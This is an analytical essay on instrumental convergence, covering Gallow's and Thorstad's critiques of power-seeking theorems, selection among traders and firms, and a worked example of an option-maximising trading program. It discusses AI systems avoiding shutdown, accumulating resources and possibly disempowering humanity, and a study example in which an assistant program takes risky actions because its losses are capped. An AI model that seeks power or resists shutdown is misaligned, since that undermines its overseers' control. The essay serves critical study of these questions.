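Gallow posted a draft of his paper on LessWrong under the title *Instrumental Convergence?*, and one reader argued that his conclusion didn't follow because none of his models contains an action that resembles acquiring resources or improving technology. Such actions are useful because they put an agent in a better position for later choices, which doesn't help an agent that makes only one choice.

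Gallow answered that he was trying to prove things about every possible decision, not about one model. If Sia is resolute, a long series of choices becomes a single choice among plans, and any two plans are equally likely to be the better one. He added that two biases would oppose each other. More plans might begin with gathering resources, but those plans might also leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias would be stronger.

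The reader then made a better objection, arguing that the question is how the best plan begins, not whether one particular plan is as likely as another. Even if any two plans have an equal chance of being the better one, almost all of the best plans could start with improving technology. The reader imagined an agent that can change the world only by 0.01 up or down until it improves its technology, after which it can make changes of 0.1. The number of available actions stays the same, so improving its technology gives the agent more control but no more choices.

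A small example shows how far this succeeds. An agent has three days to adjust a dial that starts at zero. On the first day it can either fit a stronger motor or do nothing. On each of the next two days it turns the dial up or down.

| First day | Where the dial can end up |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | −0.02, 0 (in two ways) or 0.02 |
| Fit the motor | −0.2, 0 (in two ways) or 0.2 |

An agent that wants the dial as high as possible should fit the motor, and so should one that wants it as low as possible. An agent that wants the dial at zero can do either. But if an agent has desires of Gallow's kind, each complete course of events gets a separate random number. Four courses of events include the motor and four don't, so the agent fits the motor only half the time. This agent treats readings of 0.2 and 0.02 as different outcomes, not as more and less of the same thing.

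The reader is therefore right that Gallow's result about pairs of plans doesn't rule out a strong bias towards resources. But the bias appears only if the agent tends to value similar outcomes similarly, so that more control over the dial helps it get more of what it wants. Several people in the discussion found this assumption more realistic than Gallow's independent numbers, and for most things people want it surely is. Someone who would like a warm house would usually also like one half a degree warmer or cooler. Gallow does show that rationality alone, without such assumptions about desires, doesn't lead an agent to seek wealth.

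Another participant went further and objected to the whole idea of a "randomly selected goal". They thought the only non-arbitrary distribution of goals is the one that results from how people actually train AI systems.

### What the power-seeking theorems leave open

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a similar objection to the results of Turner and colleagues and of Benson-Tilsen and Soares. He argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make, not what would happen if nobody used any judgement. Somebody has to decide how much Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent cares about each region it could take resources from. If its designers make it care most about the region where people live, the same mathematics implies that it will bring resources to people. Thorstad finds it unsurprising that an agent that doesn't care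 about people at all would treat them badly.

He objects to Turner and colleagues' method of shuffling a goal's rewards. Suppose a man could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. The values can be assigned to the four acts in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the man would do best to commit a crime. This gives us no reason to fear him, because he acts on the values he has, and the way he came by them made the other arrangements unlikely. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the share of shuffled goals that favour crime without making him any more dangerous.

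Thorstad also tries to use the counting argument to support the opposite conclusion. In the earlier example, a far-sighted robot with random goals stayed on 67 percent of the time because it could choose between two rooms and had only one way of being off. Thorstad suggests replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and there are still two rooms, the robot would choose Dreamland 80 percent of the time by the same arithmetic.

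If we accept this result, we have an easy way to make such robots safe. But if we think a clever robot would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, we have to give up the assumption that let us count outcomes. The dial raised the same problem, since we learn little from the number of options until we know which ones the agent regards as alike. Dreamland is less of a problem for Tarsney's argument about money, because a woman who can move the odds further in every direction has better prospects whatever she wants. A roomful of sheep doesn't help someone who wants to visit her sister.

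Much of Thorstad's criticism targets a stronger claim than the behaviour claim. He separates the idea that agents will pursue things like money and power from the idea that they will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He hopes to be paid every month, and says that most people sometimes pursue money, but hardly anyone wants to rule the world. He is surely right that a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't establish the stronger claim. But a trader who buys low and sells high only needs to pursue money in the ordinary way, and Thorstad doesn't deny that agents do that.

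Thorstad's 2026 paper keeps the objections to Turner and colleagues and adds a reply to a less formal argument, that designers will fail to give AI systems the goals they intended. He accepts that this happens. For example, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but in places with many keys it collected keys and ignored the chests. But he thinks such failures are much less likely to be extreme in systems that understand what people mean. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave moral reasons.

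That answer is good evidence that the model can recognise a terrible plan when somebody describes it, but weak evidence about what a system would do if, while pursuing a goal over many steps, it found a harmful shortcut that nobody had mentioned. People also sometimes do things they would call a bad idea if asked, such as robbing a bank.

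## Selection: traders who look purposeful because the others went broke

The arguments so far concern how an agent chooses. But a market can fill up with sensible-looking traders even if none of them chooses sensibly, because those who trade badly lose their money and leave. On this view, traders can look sensible without having a goal or a drive to keep their options open.

Suppose 100,000 people start trading, each with a habit they picked up by accident and never change. A thousand are careful and 99,000 are reckless. Each year, 10 percent of the remaining careful traders and half of the remaining reckless ones go broke and never come back.

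| Years | Careful traders left | Reckless traders left | Careful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1 percent |
| 1 | 900 | 49,500 | 2 percent |
| 5 | 590 | 3,094 | 16 percent |
| 10 | 349 | 97 | 78 percent |
| 15 | 206 | 3 | 99 percent |

Somebody who first visits this market in year fifteen doesn't see the 99,791 people who left. The visitor could predict almost every remaining trader well by assuming that they all want to avoid *ruin*, a fall in wealth to the level where they can no longer trade. The traders' behaviour is goal-directed in the weak sense, although none of them has changed since the first day.

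### Alchian and Friedman on firms

The economist Armen Alchian applied this reasoning to firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that profit maximisation, which textbooks assumed firms pursue, gives a manager no usable instruction under uncertainty. One plan may have a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of loss, and nobody can know in advance which will bring in more. A firm stays in business by making a profit, whatever its reasons for acting as it did. That profit doesn't have to be the largest possible, because a firm can outdo its competitors without doing as well as it could.

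Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that all the traffic will soon be on it, even though the travellers don't know. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will move too, without any traveller changing course, because those stranded on that road can now drive on. Alchian thought it more accurate to say that the environment had "adopted" the successful travellers than that they had adapted to it.

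He made the same point about wages. Suppose wages rise, and every employer truthfully tells a researcher that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already had fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average number of workers per machine falls. The prediction is about firms as a group, and it can be right even if no single firm responds to the change.

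Long survival may also be luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss has drawn level. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. We can therefore infer little about managers' foresight from a firm's having lasted a century unless we also know how many firms started out and what risks they took.

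Milton Friedman drew a bolder conclusion in 1953. According to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), he thought that natural selection among firms helped to justify treating them *as if* they maximised profit, whatever their managers had in mind. But selection can only preserve behaviour that somebody has tried. If all 100,000 traders had been reckless, the few left in year fifteen would have been reckless too. Alchian recognised this, and wrote that how common a behaviour becomes depends both on how well it survives and on how often somebody tries it.

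He also did not believe that real firms act at random. He expected them to copy what successful firms seemed to have in common, and he thought that some would innovate by copying imperfectly. Imitation lets a good habit spread before everyone else goes broke, but it requires people who want to succeed.

Surviving and making the most profit can also require different policies. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed this in 1999 for firms whose owners want the largest expected stream of dividends, counting later dividends for less. Such owners take out any earnings above a certain level, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt the firm. Suppose a firm has 3 coins in reserve and each year has a 60 percent chance of gaining a coin and a 40 percent chance of losing one. If the owners leave all the profits in the firm, its chance of ever going broke is about 30 percent. If they take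 out everything above 3 coins, it is certain to go broke eventually, although they may collect dividends for many years first. A market that has run for a long time should therefore contain more of the firms that keep their profits, even if the others served their owners better.

### Traders who bid at random

In 1962, the economist Gary Becker showed that a limited budget can make people appear to respond sensibly to prices. A customer with 5 coins in the shop with three goods can afford five bundles, two of which include the 3-coin good. If she picks a bundle at random, she buys that good 40 percent of the time. If its price rises to 4 coins, she can afford only four bundles, one of which includes it, so she buys it 25 percent of the time. Her demand falls when the price rises, as it would if she chose deliberately.

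Gode and Sunder (1993) extended this idea to a whole market in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. In *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), Shyam Sunder recalls that the work began with a course on program trading that he taught at Carnegie Mellon University after the 1987 stock market crash. His students had written trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his. He and Dan Gode wrote a program whose one-line strategy was to pick prices at random. A market of twelve copies did so well that they spent months looking for errors. They found many, but none that changed the result.

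*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) explains that the published experiment had twelve traders in each market. A buyer earned the difference between her private value for a unit and the price she paid, and a seller earned the difference between the price and his private cost. Buyers could raise their bids and sellers could lower their asking prices at any time. When a bid and an asking price met or crossed, the unit sold at whichever price came first. Business students traded in some markets and random programs in the others, under five patterns of supply and demand.

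The unconstrained programs picked a random whole number from 1 to 200. The constrained programs did too, but a buyer could not bid above her value and a seller could not ask for less than his cost. Gode and Sunder called this rule a budget constraint. They measured *efficiency*, the traders' total gains as a share of the most they could have gained together. The students and the constrained programs both reached about 99 percent, and the unconstrained programs about 90 percent.

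To see how the constraint helps, suppose two buyers value a unit at 100 and 60, and two sellers have costs of 30 and 80. The best result is a single sale, from the 30-cost seller to the 100-value buyer, for a total gain of 70. Unconstrained programs may also make a sale between the other two, at a combined loss of 20, which cuts efficiency to 71 percent. The constraint prevents this sale because any price would cause at least one of them a loss. It also makes the higher-value buyer more likely to get the first unit. If both buyers bid at random between zero and their own values, the higher-value buyer outbids the other 70 percent of the time.

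None of these traders went broke, and Sunder lists natural selection among the things the market did without. The experiment therefore supports a slightly different idea, that good rules can make a market look intelligent when its traders are not. A rule against losses prevented bad trades, whereas bankruptcy removes bad traders only after they have made bad trades.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that this rule was a budget constraint. A buyer who has 500 coins and values a unit at 100 can afford to bid 300. She refrains only because she doesn't want to lose money, and whoever runs the market can't enforce this because he doesn't know her value. On their account, Gode and Sunder took away most of the traders' intelligence but left them the small goal of never accepting a loss. Sunder replies, in effect, that this condition is so weak that it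 is almost the same as the market's own rules on payment. Gjerstad and Shachat have the better argument, since removing the condition accounts for the whole drop from 99 to 90 percent. Selection might produce the same condition over time by bankrupting everyone who bids too high, but the experiment didn't test this.

They also deny that prices settled down. In their simulations, the typical spread of prices within a trading period (the median standard deviation) was 8.53 for the constrained programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a program with simple learning. Total gains also don't show how each trader did. According to *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021), the constrained programs matched people on efficiency, but their individual profits were further from what theory predicts.

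### When supply and demand have different shapes

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, argued that even the average price came out right only because of the supply and demand that Gode and Sunder had chosen. Suppose every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should keep the price close to 50. But a constrained random seller asks for anything between 50 and 200, so no unit can sell for less than 50, most sell for more, and the average price is too high. Cliff and Bruten could predict the size of this error from probability theory alone. When they added simple learning to the random programs, the results came much closer to those of human traders.

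Their objection weakens the claim about prices more than the claim about efficiency. *Time Matters* (2021) describes the random programs as less efficient than humans too when supply is flat, but in this example all the sellers have the same cost, so the total gain is the same whichever of them makes the sale. Sunder says that he and Gode studied further cases after other economists raised a similar worry at a conference. In one simple model, where an unlimited number of unsuitable buyers and sellers can get in the way of the only worthwhile trade, expected efficiency falls to about 80 percent at worst.

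A more serious problem for the selection view is that the random traders are easy to beat. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman let a program learn by trial and error in a market of such traders, and it found strategies more profitable than the random traders' strategies. The random traders do well as a group, but a newcomer explicitly seeking profit could take some of their money.

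### Whether accurate traders end up with the money

Many economists have argued that markets reward accurate beliefs. In 1964, Paul Cootner wrote that traders who forecast better than others would grow richer and gain more influence on prices, which would bring prices closer to their true values. Blume and Easley's survey explains when this is right.

Suppose Ann and Ben have 50 coins each and bet all their money every day on whether a stock will rise or fall. It rises 60 percent of the time. Ann knows this and puts 60 percent of her money on a rise and 40 percent on a fall. Ben thinks the odds are even and puts half on each. They split the whole pot in proportion to how much each bet on the correct outcome. If the stock rises on the first day, Ann ends with 54.5 coins and Ben with 45.5, because she placed 30 of the 55 coins bet on a rise. If it falls, she has 44.4 and he has 55.6.

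Each rise therefore multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's by 1.2, and each fall multiplies it by 0.8. After 60 rises and 40 falls, Ann has about 7.5 times as much as Ben, or 88 percent of all the money. Over time, her share approaches 100 percent. Blume and Easley proved a general version of this result for *complete markets*, where people can bet on everything that might affect them. If all the traders are equally patient and total wealth stays within fixed bounds, only those with the most accurate beliefs keep any wealth in the long run, whatever their attitudes to risk.

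Ann only needs to be less wrong than Ben. If Cal replaced her, and Cal believed that the stock rises 80 percent of the time, Ben would take most of Cal's money, even though Ben's own beliefs would be no better than before.

Saving matters as well. If Ann spends 3 percent of her wealth every day and Ben spends nothing, she has only 26 percent of the money after the same hundred days, and her share keeps shrinking towards zero. Her better forecasts can make up for spending of up to about 2 percent a day.

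Selection can fail in incomplete markets, where some bets are unavailable. Blume and Easley describe a market in which overoptimistic traders push up the price of an asset. Traders with correct beliefs think it is too expensive and prefer to spend more of their money now. That is the best choice for them, but they save so little that the optimists end up with all the wealth. Someone who judged the traders by who was left would wrongly conclude that optimism was wise.

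In 1990, J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed that traders with false beliefs can earn higher average returns because they take more risk. Average returns don't determine who survives, but in 1991 they argued that overconfident traders can eventually hold most of the wealth. Suppose a share is equally likely to gain 30 percent or lose 20 percent each year. A cautious woman who understands the risk keeps a quarter of her wealth in the share and the rest in cash. An overconfident man who underestimates the risk keeps three quarters of his in the share. After one good year and one bad year, she is 2.1 percent richer and he is 4.1 percent richer. After fifty such pairs of years, her money has almost tripled and his has grown more than sevenfold.

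The 1991 result assumes that the traders' own purchases don't affect prices. Blume and Easley object that, under this assumption, the two groups aren't really trading with each other. If overconfident people held most of the wealth in an ordinary market, their mistakes would affect prices, and better-informed traders might be able to profit from them. The example is still a useful warning against inferring purpose or skill from wealth. The cautious woman ends up poorer because she dislikes risk, and she may be content with that exchange.

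### Self-perpetuation as the only goal

A much stronger form of the selection argument also covers everything that lasts. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jamie Freestone argues that if anything deserves to be called a goal, it is self-perpetuation. Bostrom and Omohundro would expect a capable AI that manages someone's schedule to protect itself so that it can keep managing the schedule. Freestone thinks this is backwards, and that managing the schedule could become a lasting aim only if it helped the system persist, because anything that fails to persist soon stops pursuing its other aims.

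His main example is a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The squid feeds the bacteria sugar, and their glow hides its outline against the night sky from predators below. In open water, glowing would expose the bacteria to predators. So each one releases a little of a signalling chemical and lights up only when the chemical around it is concentrated, which happens when many bacteria are packed together inside a squid. No bacterium understands any of this, but those that glowed at the wrong time left fewer descendants.

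Selection is a convincing explanation here because the bacteria have been copying themselves for a very long time. It may even explain where final goals come from, a question Bostrom left open. Animals that got hungry presumably left more descendants than animals that didn't, and a hungry animal today does want food. In that case, though, selection has produced an actual goal, not just the appearance of one.

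Freestone admits that his central claim, that whatever fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, is a tautology. Alchian's prediction about the travellers was informative because it depended on a further fact, the location of the petrol. Without such a fact, the claim that survivors are good at surviving is true whether a market is full of careful traders or lucky gamblers.

Survival also isn't necessarily the goal just because every other goal requires it. A woman who takes a train to visit her sister needs the brakes to work, but her goal is to see her sister. And it is often unclear what is supposed to survive. A salmon that dies after spawning has failed to preserve itself but has passed on its genes. A calendar program can last for decades without doing anything to protect itself, because people copy software they find useful and delete software that gets in their way.

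The thesis is least informative about a single new system. Somebody who joins the market in the opening example has a 1 percent chance of being careful, even though careful traders will make up 99 percent of the survivors in fifteen years. Freestone himself lists predators that eat too many of their prey, parasites that kill their hosts and the many species that have gone extinct. He also allows that a powerful AI might put all its resources into a doomed project and then stop working. His thesis is compatible with a new system that protects itself and with one that doesn't. More usefully, he suggests that people are safe from a rogue AI as long as its tasks have no connection with its own survival and reproduction, which somebody could check.

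Selection is also a poor explanation of Entropica's trading, unless its makers tried many versions and showed only the one that made money. To find out whether a trader has a goal, an observer should change the conditions and watch her rather than the market. Suppose a stock that used to move between 10 and 20 coins starts to move between 30 and 40. If she keeps waiting to buy at 11, she probably just had a habit that suited the old range. If she starts buying at 31 instead, the bankruptcy of other traders can't explain her adjustment.

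## A stock trader that only seeks options, worked through

Suppose someone writes a trading program whose only goal is to keep as many options open as it can. It has no separate goal of making a profit, and no careless rivals whose bankruptcy could make it seem successful by comparison. Whether it buys low and sells high depends on how its author defines and counts options and on its price forecasts.

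### Counting options without judging them

The obvious way to avoid giving the program a hidden goal is to count the options, giving each the same weight. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that this counting rule follows from three reasonable-looking conditions. A person who can have only tea is exactly as free as one who can have only coffee. A choice of two drinks gives more freedom than either drink alone. And if two people both gain the same drink, or both lose it, whoever had more freedom before still has more.

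These lead to counting because they make sets of the same size equal. Tea alone and coffee alone offer equal freedom, and adding milk as an option to each keeps them equal, so tea or milk equals coffee or milk. Milk alone and juice alone are also equal, so coffee or milk equals coffee or juice. Tea or milk therefore equals coffee or juice. The same reasoning applies to any two pairs of drinks, and to larger sets of equal size. Since an extra drink always adds freedom, only the number of drinks matters. Pattanaik and Xu called this a "naive principle".

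Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, looked for the condition responsible by weakening the others. If adding a second drink only has to leave freedom no lower than before, one more ranking becomes possible, in which all sets give equal freedom. If taking the same drink away from two people may also change how they compare, a ranking can count options up to some fixed number and ignore the rest. All these rankings still depend only on how many options there are. This dependence therefore comes mostly from the assumption that any single option gives as much freedom as any other.

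The economist Amartya Sen objected that three bad options are less valuable than three good ones. For example, a choice among shares in three bankrupt companies seems to give an investor less than a choice among shares in three sound ones. Sen's view that freedom depends on the value of the options led other researchers to propose freedom rankings based on what people prefer, as Costella (2023) explains in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*.

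The simplest of these gives a set the value of its best option. But a program that ranks sets this way needs preferences, which its author was trying to leave out. Preferences can also change to fit the circumstances. In Costella's example, Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government closes the medical schools, and then he comes to prefer farming. If his freedom depends on whether he can have his favourite job, he gets his freedom back by changing his mind. In the same way, a trader who lost all his money could regain his freedom if he stopped wanting anything.

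Some researchers suggest using only the preferences a person could reasonably have, but they don't agree on what is reasonable. Costella would instead use people's actual preferences to judge whether an option helps a person express what she cares about. That requires meaningful alternatives she could turn down, so Bob's change of mind would not be enough.

Combining quantity and quality is also difficult. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* argues that five plausible conditions cannot all hold, and a simplified case shows the kind of problem involved. Suppose a choice between two films has some value because reasonable people disagree about which is better. Suppose also that extra options never reduce this value, but that an option adds nothing if everyone would rank it below one already available. A woman whose only option is a free holiday that everyone prefers to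 any film has no choice, and offering her the first film and then the second adds nothing. So the holiday and both films together give her no valuable choice, although the films alone would have given her some.

A different approach, closer to Kreps's, assumes that people don't yet know what they will want. Kenneth Arrow proposed assigning a probability to each set of preferences a person might turn out to have, then averaging how well she would do with each. Foster notes that this method can agree exactly with counting the options if every possible ranking of them is equally likely. Bare counting is therefore less neutral than it seems, because it can match a specific guess about what people will want.

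### A stock that moves between 10 and 20

Money avoids some of these problems. A customer with 20 coins can buy anything she could buy with 10, so the larger sum gives her at least as many options however anyone values them. Suppose the program has 10 coins and apples sell for one coin each. It can buy any number from 0 to 10, which gives it 11 options. If it instead buys a share at 10 and sells it at 20, it will have 21 options. A second trade like this leaves it with 40 coins and 41 options, and after ten it has 10,240 coins. Its holdings grow exponentially, like Entropica's in the video, although its only instruction is to increase the number of apples it could buy.

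As with Entropica, though, the program will do this only if it predicts that the price will come back up. Suppose the price moves one coin at a time and is equally likely to rise or fall, except that it always rises from 10 and always falls from 20. The table compares two programs when the price is 10. One uses the correct probabilities, and the other assigns equal probabilities to a rise and a fall at 10 too.

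| Steps ahead | Average price expected by a program that knows the range | Average price expected by one that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 10 |
| Very many | 15 | 10 |

If the first program looks far enough ahead, it buys when the price is below 15 and sells when it is above. The second has no more reason to buy at 10 than at 20. Both seek options equally, so the difference in their trading comes entirely from their assumptions about the price.

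When a rise and a fall really are equally likely, no strategy can raise expected wealth. The average gain at each step is the number of shares held times the average change in price, which is zero. This is true however the program uses past prices to decide how many shares to hold, so its gains over any fixed number of steps also average zero. For example, it could buy a share at 10 and wait until the price reaches either 20 or 0. Each happens half the time, so the program ends up with 10 coins on average, which is what it started with. (Doubling the stake after every loss seems to beat the odds, but only for someone with unlimited credit and time.)

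A program that counts options may still rank taking this fair gamble above or below refusing it, depending on what its money can buy. The first row of the table uses the earlier shop, which sold one each of three goods, priced at 2, 3 and 5 coins. In the last row, the shop sells any number of apples and pears at one coin each.

| What the shop sells | Options with 10 coins for certain | Average options with an even chance of 20 coins or nothing |
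|---|---|---|
| One each of three goods | 8 | 4.5 |
| Apples | 11 | 11 |
| Apples and pears | 66 | 116 |

The program refuses the gamble in the first shop, is indifferent in the second and accepts in the third. An economist watching it would call it risk-averse in the first shop and risk-seeking in the third, even though its instruction never changed. The contents of the shop determine its attitude to risk, which most economic models attribute to the agent's goals.

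### Path entropy in dollars

The path entropy that Wissner-Gross and Freer used depends on which future paths are possible and how probable each one is. The calculation below is this report's own and applies their measure to a standard model of investing.

A trader has W dollars and continuously adjusts its holding to keep a constant fraction f of its wealth in a share. If f is 0.5, half of its money is in the share and half is in cash. If f is 2, it has borrowed an amount equal to its wealth and put everything in the share. Cash earns nothing and borrowing is free. The share has a *drift* μ (mu) of 0.05, meaning it gains about 5 percent a year on average, and a *volatility* σ (sigma) of 0.20, meaning its yearly swings are typically about 20 percent.

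The logarithm of the trader's wealth then grows at an average yearly rate of

g = fμ − f²σ²/2

The second term is there because equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel out. Someone who gains 20 percent and then loses 20 percent has 96 percent of what she started with.

If a path is the trader's wealth at the end of each of the next N years, its path entropy in dollars is

N ln W + N(N + 1)g/2 + N ln(fσ) + a constant

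The third term measures how unpredictable the percentage changes are. Each year's change in the logarithm of wealth follows a bell curve with a spread of fσ, and the entropy of a bell curve is the logarithm of its spread plus a constant. The first two terms come from converting percentages into dollars. A 10 percent swing is 10 dollars for a trader with 100 dollars and 100 dollars for one with 1,000, so the conversion adds the average logarithm of wealth in each year to that year's entropy. In year t this average is ln W + gt. Over N years the averages add up to N ln W + g(1 + 2 + … + N), or N ln W + gN(N + 1)/2.

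Path entropy in dollars therefore rises with wealth. The first and third terms combine into N ln(fσW), where fσW is a typical first-year swing in dollars. Doubling wealth doubles the swings, and larger swings count as more open futures under this measure.

To find the best fraction, we ask where a small change in f makes no difference to the total. This happens when

σ²f² − μf = 2/(N + 1)

The positive solution depends on how far ahead the trader looks.

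| Horizon in years | Best fraction f | Growth rate g |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.85 | −0.020 |
| 100 | 1.57 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 0.031 |
| No limit | 1.25 | 0.031 |

The last row is the *Kelly fraction*, the bet size that makes a gambler's money grow fastest in the long run, which John Kelly worked out in 1956. For this share it is μ/σ², or 1.25. The middle term of the path entropy contains N(N + 1), so over a long horizon growth matters far more than anything else. Someone watching the trader with the thousand-year horizon would reasonably conclude that it was trying to get rich as fast as it could.

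The trader with the ten-year horizon borrows so much that after ten years its average wealth is about four times what it started with, but its median wealth is 18 percent below its starting wealth. A few lucky paths account for the high average. At any horizon below 15 years, the best fraction reduces median wealth.

Changing the share's drift, with the horizon kept at ten years, tests more directly whether the trader seeks profit. With no drift, the trader can't expect to gain anything by holding the share, yet it still holds 2.13 times its wealth in it. If the share loses 5 percent a year on average and the trader can't bet on a fall, the best holding is 1.60 times its wealth. The trader borrows to buy something it expects to lose money on, because the price swings raise its path entropy by making its possible futures more varied.

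### Changing the units

We could also measure the same paths in log-dollars, so that going from 100 dollars to 110 counts as the same distance as going from 1,000 to 1,100. The path entropy is then

N ln(fσ) + a constant

W and μ no longer appear in the formula, so by this measure a trader with ten dollars has as many open futures as one with ten million, and it makes no difference whether the share tends to rise or fall. Only volatility matters, so the trader borrows as much as it can and buys the most volatile share it can find.

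Switching from dollars to cents would not change which strategy the trader prefers, because it adds the same amount to the path entropy of every strategy. A new scale can change the preference only if it stretches some parts of the old one more than others. Log-dollars do this, and so do much stranger scales. For example, we could measure a trader's wealth as one million divided by the number of dollars it has, which gives 1,000 for a trader with 1,000 dollars and 10 for one with 100,000 dollars. On this scale a poor trader's futures are more spread out than a rich one's, so a trader that maximised path entropy would prefer to be poor.

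The choice of scale therefore functions as a goal. Measuring in dollars assumes that going from one dollar to two opens up as much as going from a million to a million and one. This is defensible if every dollar buys another apple, but much less so if the second dollar pays for dinner and the one added to a million pays for nothing in particular. Pattanaik and Xu made a similar decision in their first condition, which treats tea and coffee as equal.

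This problem affects Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations less, because physicists have a standard way of measuring positions and momenta, which the laws of mechanics preserve as a system moves. We have no comparable standard for deciding whether to measure money in dollars or log-dollars.

Choosing f also goes beyond Wissner-Gross and Freer's published force, which is the gradient of path entropy at the system's current state. If f is fixed, only the trader's wealth can vary in its present state. In dollars, the gradient is N/W, so the force pushes towards more wealth and pushes a poor trader harder than a rich one. In log-dollars, the gradient is zero because the market looks the same at every level of wealth. This is one of the limits in which they say the force vanishes. It is also an example of Kappen's objection that equally strong jostling everywhere produces no force.

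Neither version specifies what the trader should buy. The trader has to pick a strategy by comparing different ways of behaving over the whole horizon, because it can't push its wealth upwards directly, the way the simulated force pushed a cart. The published equation could be used for this comparison only if we treated f as part of the present state and assumed that it would never change.

### Close to ruin

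The formula for path entropy in dollars also leaves out ruin. A trader that adjusts its holding continuously sells as the price falls, so its wealth never quite reaches zero, but a real trader can't always sell in time. If it holds 2.85 times its wealth in the share, an overnight fall of 35 percent wipes it out. Even without sudden falls, it has about a 73 percent chance of losing half its starting wealth at some point in ten years, compared with about 26 percent at the Kelly fraction. If it had to stop trading at half its starting wealth, most of its paths would end early, and it might do better to hold much less.

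Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied agents that do face ruin. The agents try to collect as much reward as possible over a fixed number of steps. Rewards and losses change an agent's budget, and it must stop if the budget reaches zero. An agent can't lose more than it has, which makes big gambles more attractive when it has little left. But an agent that goes broke also loses everything it could have earned later, and this loss grows with the number of steps.

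In one example, a player has one dollar and chooses between two coins each round. The silver coin always pays one dollar. The gold coin pays ten dollars or loses ten, with equal probability. The gold coin gains nothing on average, but a player with one dollar can lose only that dollar. With three rounds to play, starting with gold gives an expected final wealth of 6.88 dollars and starting with silver gives 6.50, if she plays as well as possible afterwards. With ten rounds, starting with silver gives 11 dollars and starting with gold gives 10, because a player who loses at the start misses the other nine rounds.

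Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that agents with small budgets gamble when the end is close enough and play safe under certain conditions, which long horizons tend to satisfy. An agent with a large enough budget can't go broke in the time left, so it takes whatever pays best on average. For example, a player with 31 dollars and three rounds to go always picks silver.

The researchers also tried the coin game on some language models from early 2025, as an informal check rather than a statistical test. Three models that reason before answering chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game, as the theory predicts. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver in the short game too, as did two models without this kind of reasoning. The prompt told the models to maximise their returns, so the test shows how well they pursue a given goal, not whether they have one of their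 own.

Unlike these agents, the trader that maximises path entropy in dollars has the same best fraction whether it has ten dollars or ten million, because nothing in the model ends its life. An agent that seeks occupancy responds to ruin because it can't vary its actions once it is broke. In the coin game, if it values only the variety of its own choices and doesn't discount the future, it starts with gold 50 percent of the time with one round to play, 37 percent with three and 32 percent with five. Like the player who wants money, it becomes more careful as the horizon lengthens. But in the three-round game it picks gold about a third of the time for variety, while the player who wants money picks it every time for the expected payoff.

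Limited liability causes more trouble when someone else bears the losses. In another example, an assistant program gains or loses points according to how satisfied a user is, and the user ends the conversation if the total reaches zero. The program has 10 points and one answer left. A moderate answer is worth 7 points on average and an extremely detailed one only 4.5, because it has a small chance of losing 100. But the program can't lose more than its 10 points, so to the program the moderate answer is worth 8 on average and the detailed one 9, and it gives the detailed one.

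Making the worst outcome worse doesn't help, since the program still can't lose more than 10 points. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that the designer has to make a safer action more rewarding instead, and that this is sure to work only if some action never leads to the outcomes the designer wants to avoid. The same problem would arise if our trader could borrow freely and its owner had to repay the debts.

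### Hoarding and spending

Every dollar the trader spends on itself lowers N ln W, and no other term in the formula rises to compensate. So if only money counts as an option, the trader never spends anything on itself. If the places it could drive to also counted, it might buy a car, but it would still buy only things that gave it more options overall.

An occupancy-seeker behaves differently because it gets credit for doing varied things, not just for being able to do them. Suppose a customer has 2 coins and visits an apple shop on two days. She can spend 0, 1 or 2 coins on the first day and any number of her remaining coins on the second, which gives her six possible plans.

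| Coins spent today | Choices left tomorrow | How often an occupancy-seeker does this |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Half the time |
| 1 | 2 | A third of the time |
| 2 | 1 | A sixth of the time |

A customer who always moves to the position with the most choices left spends nothing as long as she expects the shop to open again the next day. An occupancy-seeker with a two-day horizon picks each of the six plans equally often, because that makes its behaviour as varied as possible. It therefore buys at least one apple five times out of six.

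The hoarder and the occupancy-seeker would both want to buy a share at 10 and sell it at 20. With 4 coins instead of 2, the hoarder would have five choices on a single visit instead of three, and the occupancy-seeker would have 15 two-day plans instead of 6. It would be hard to tell them apart from their trades alone, but they behave differently in the shop, where the occupancy-seeker acts more like most people with money.

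### Whether seeking options is itself a goal

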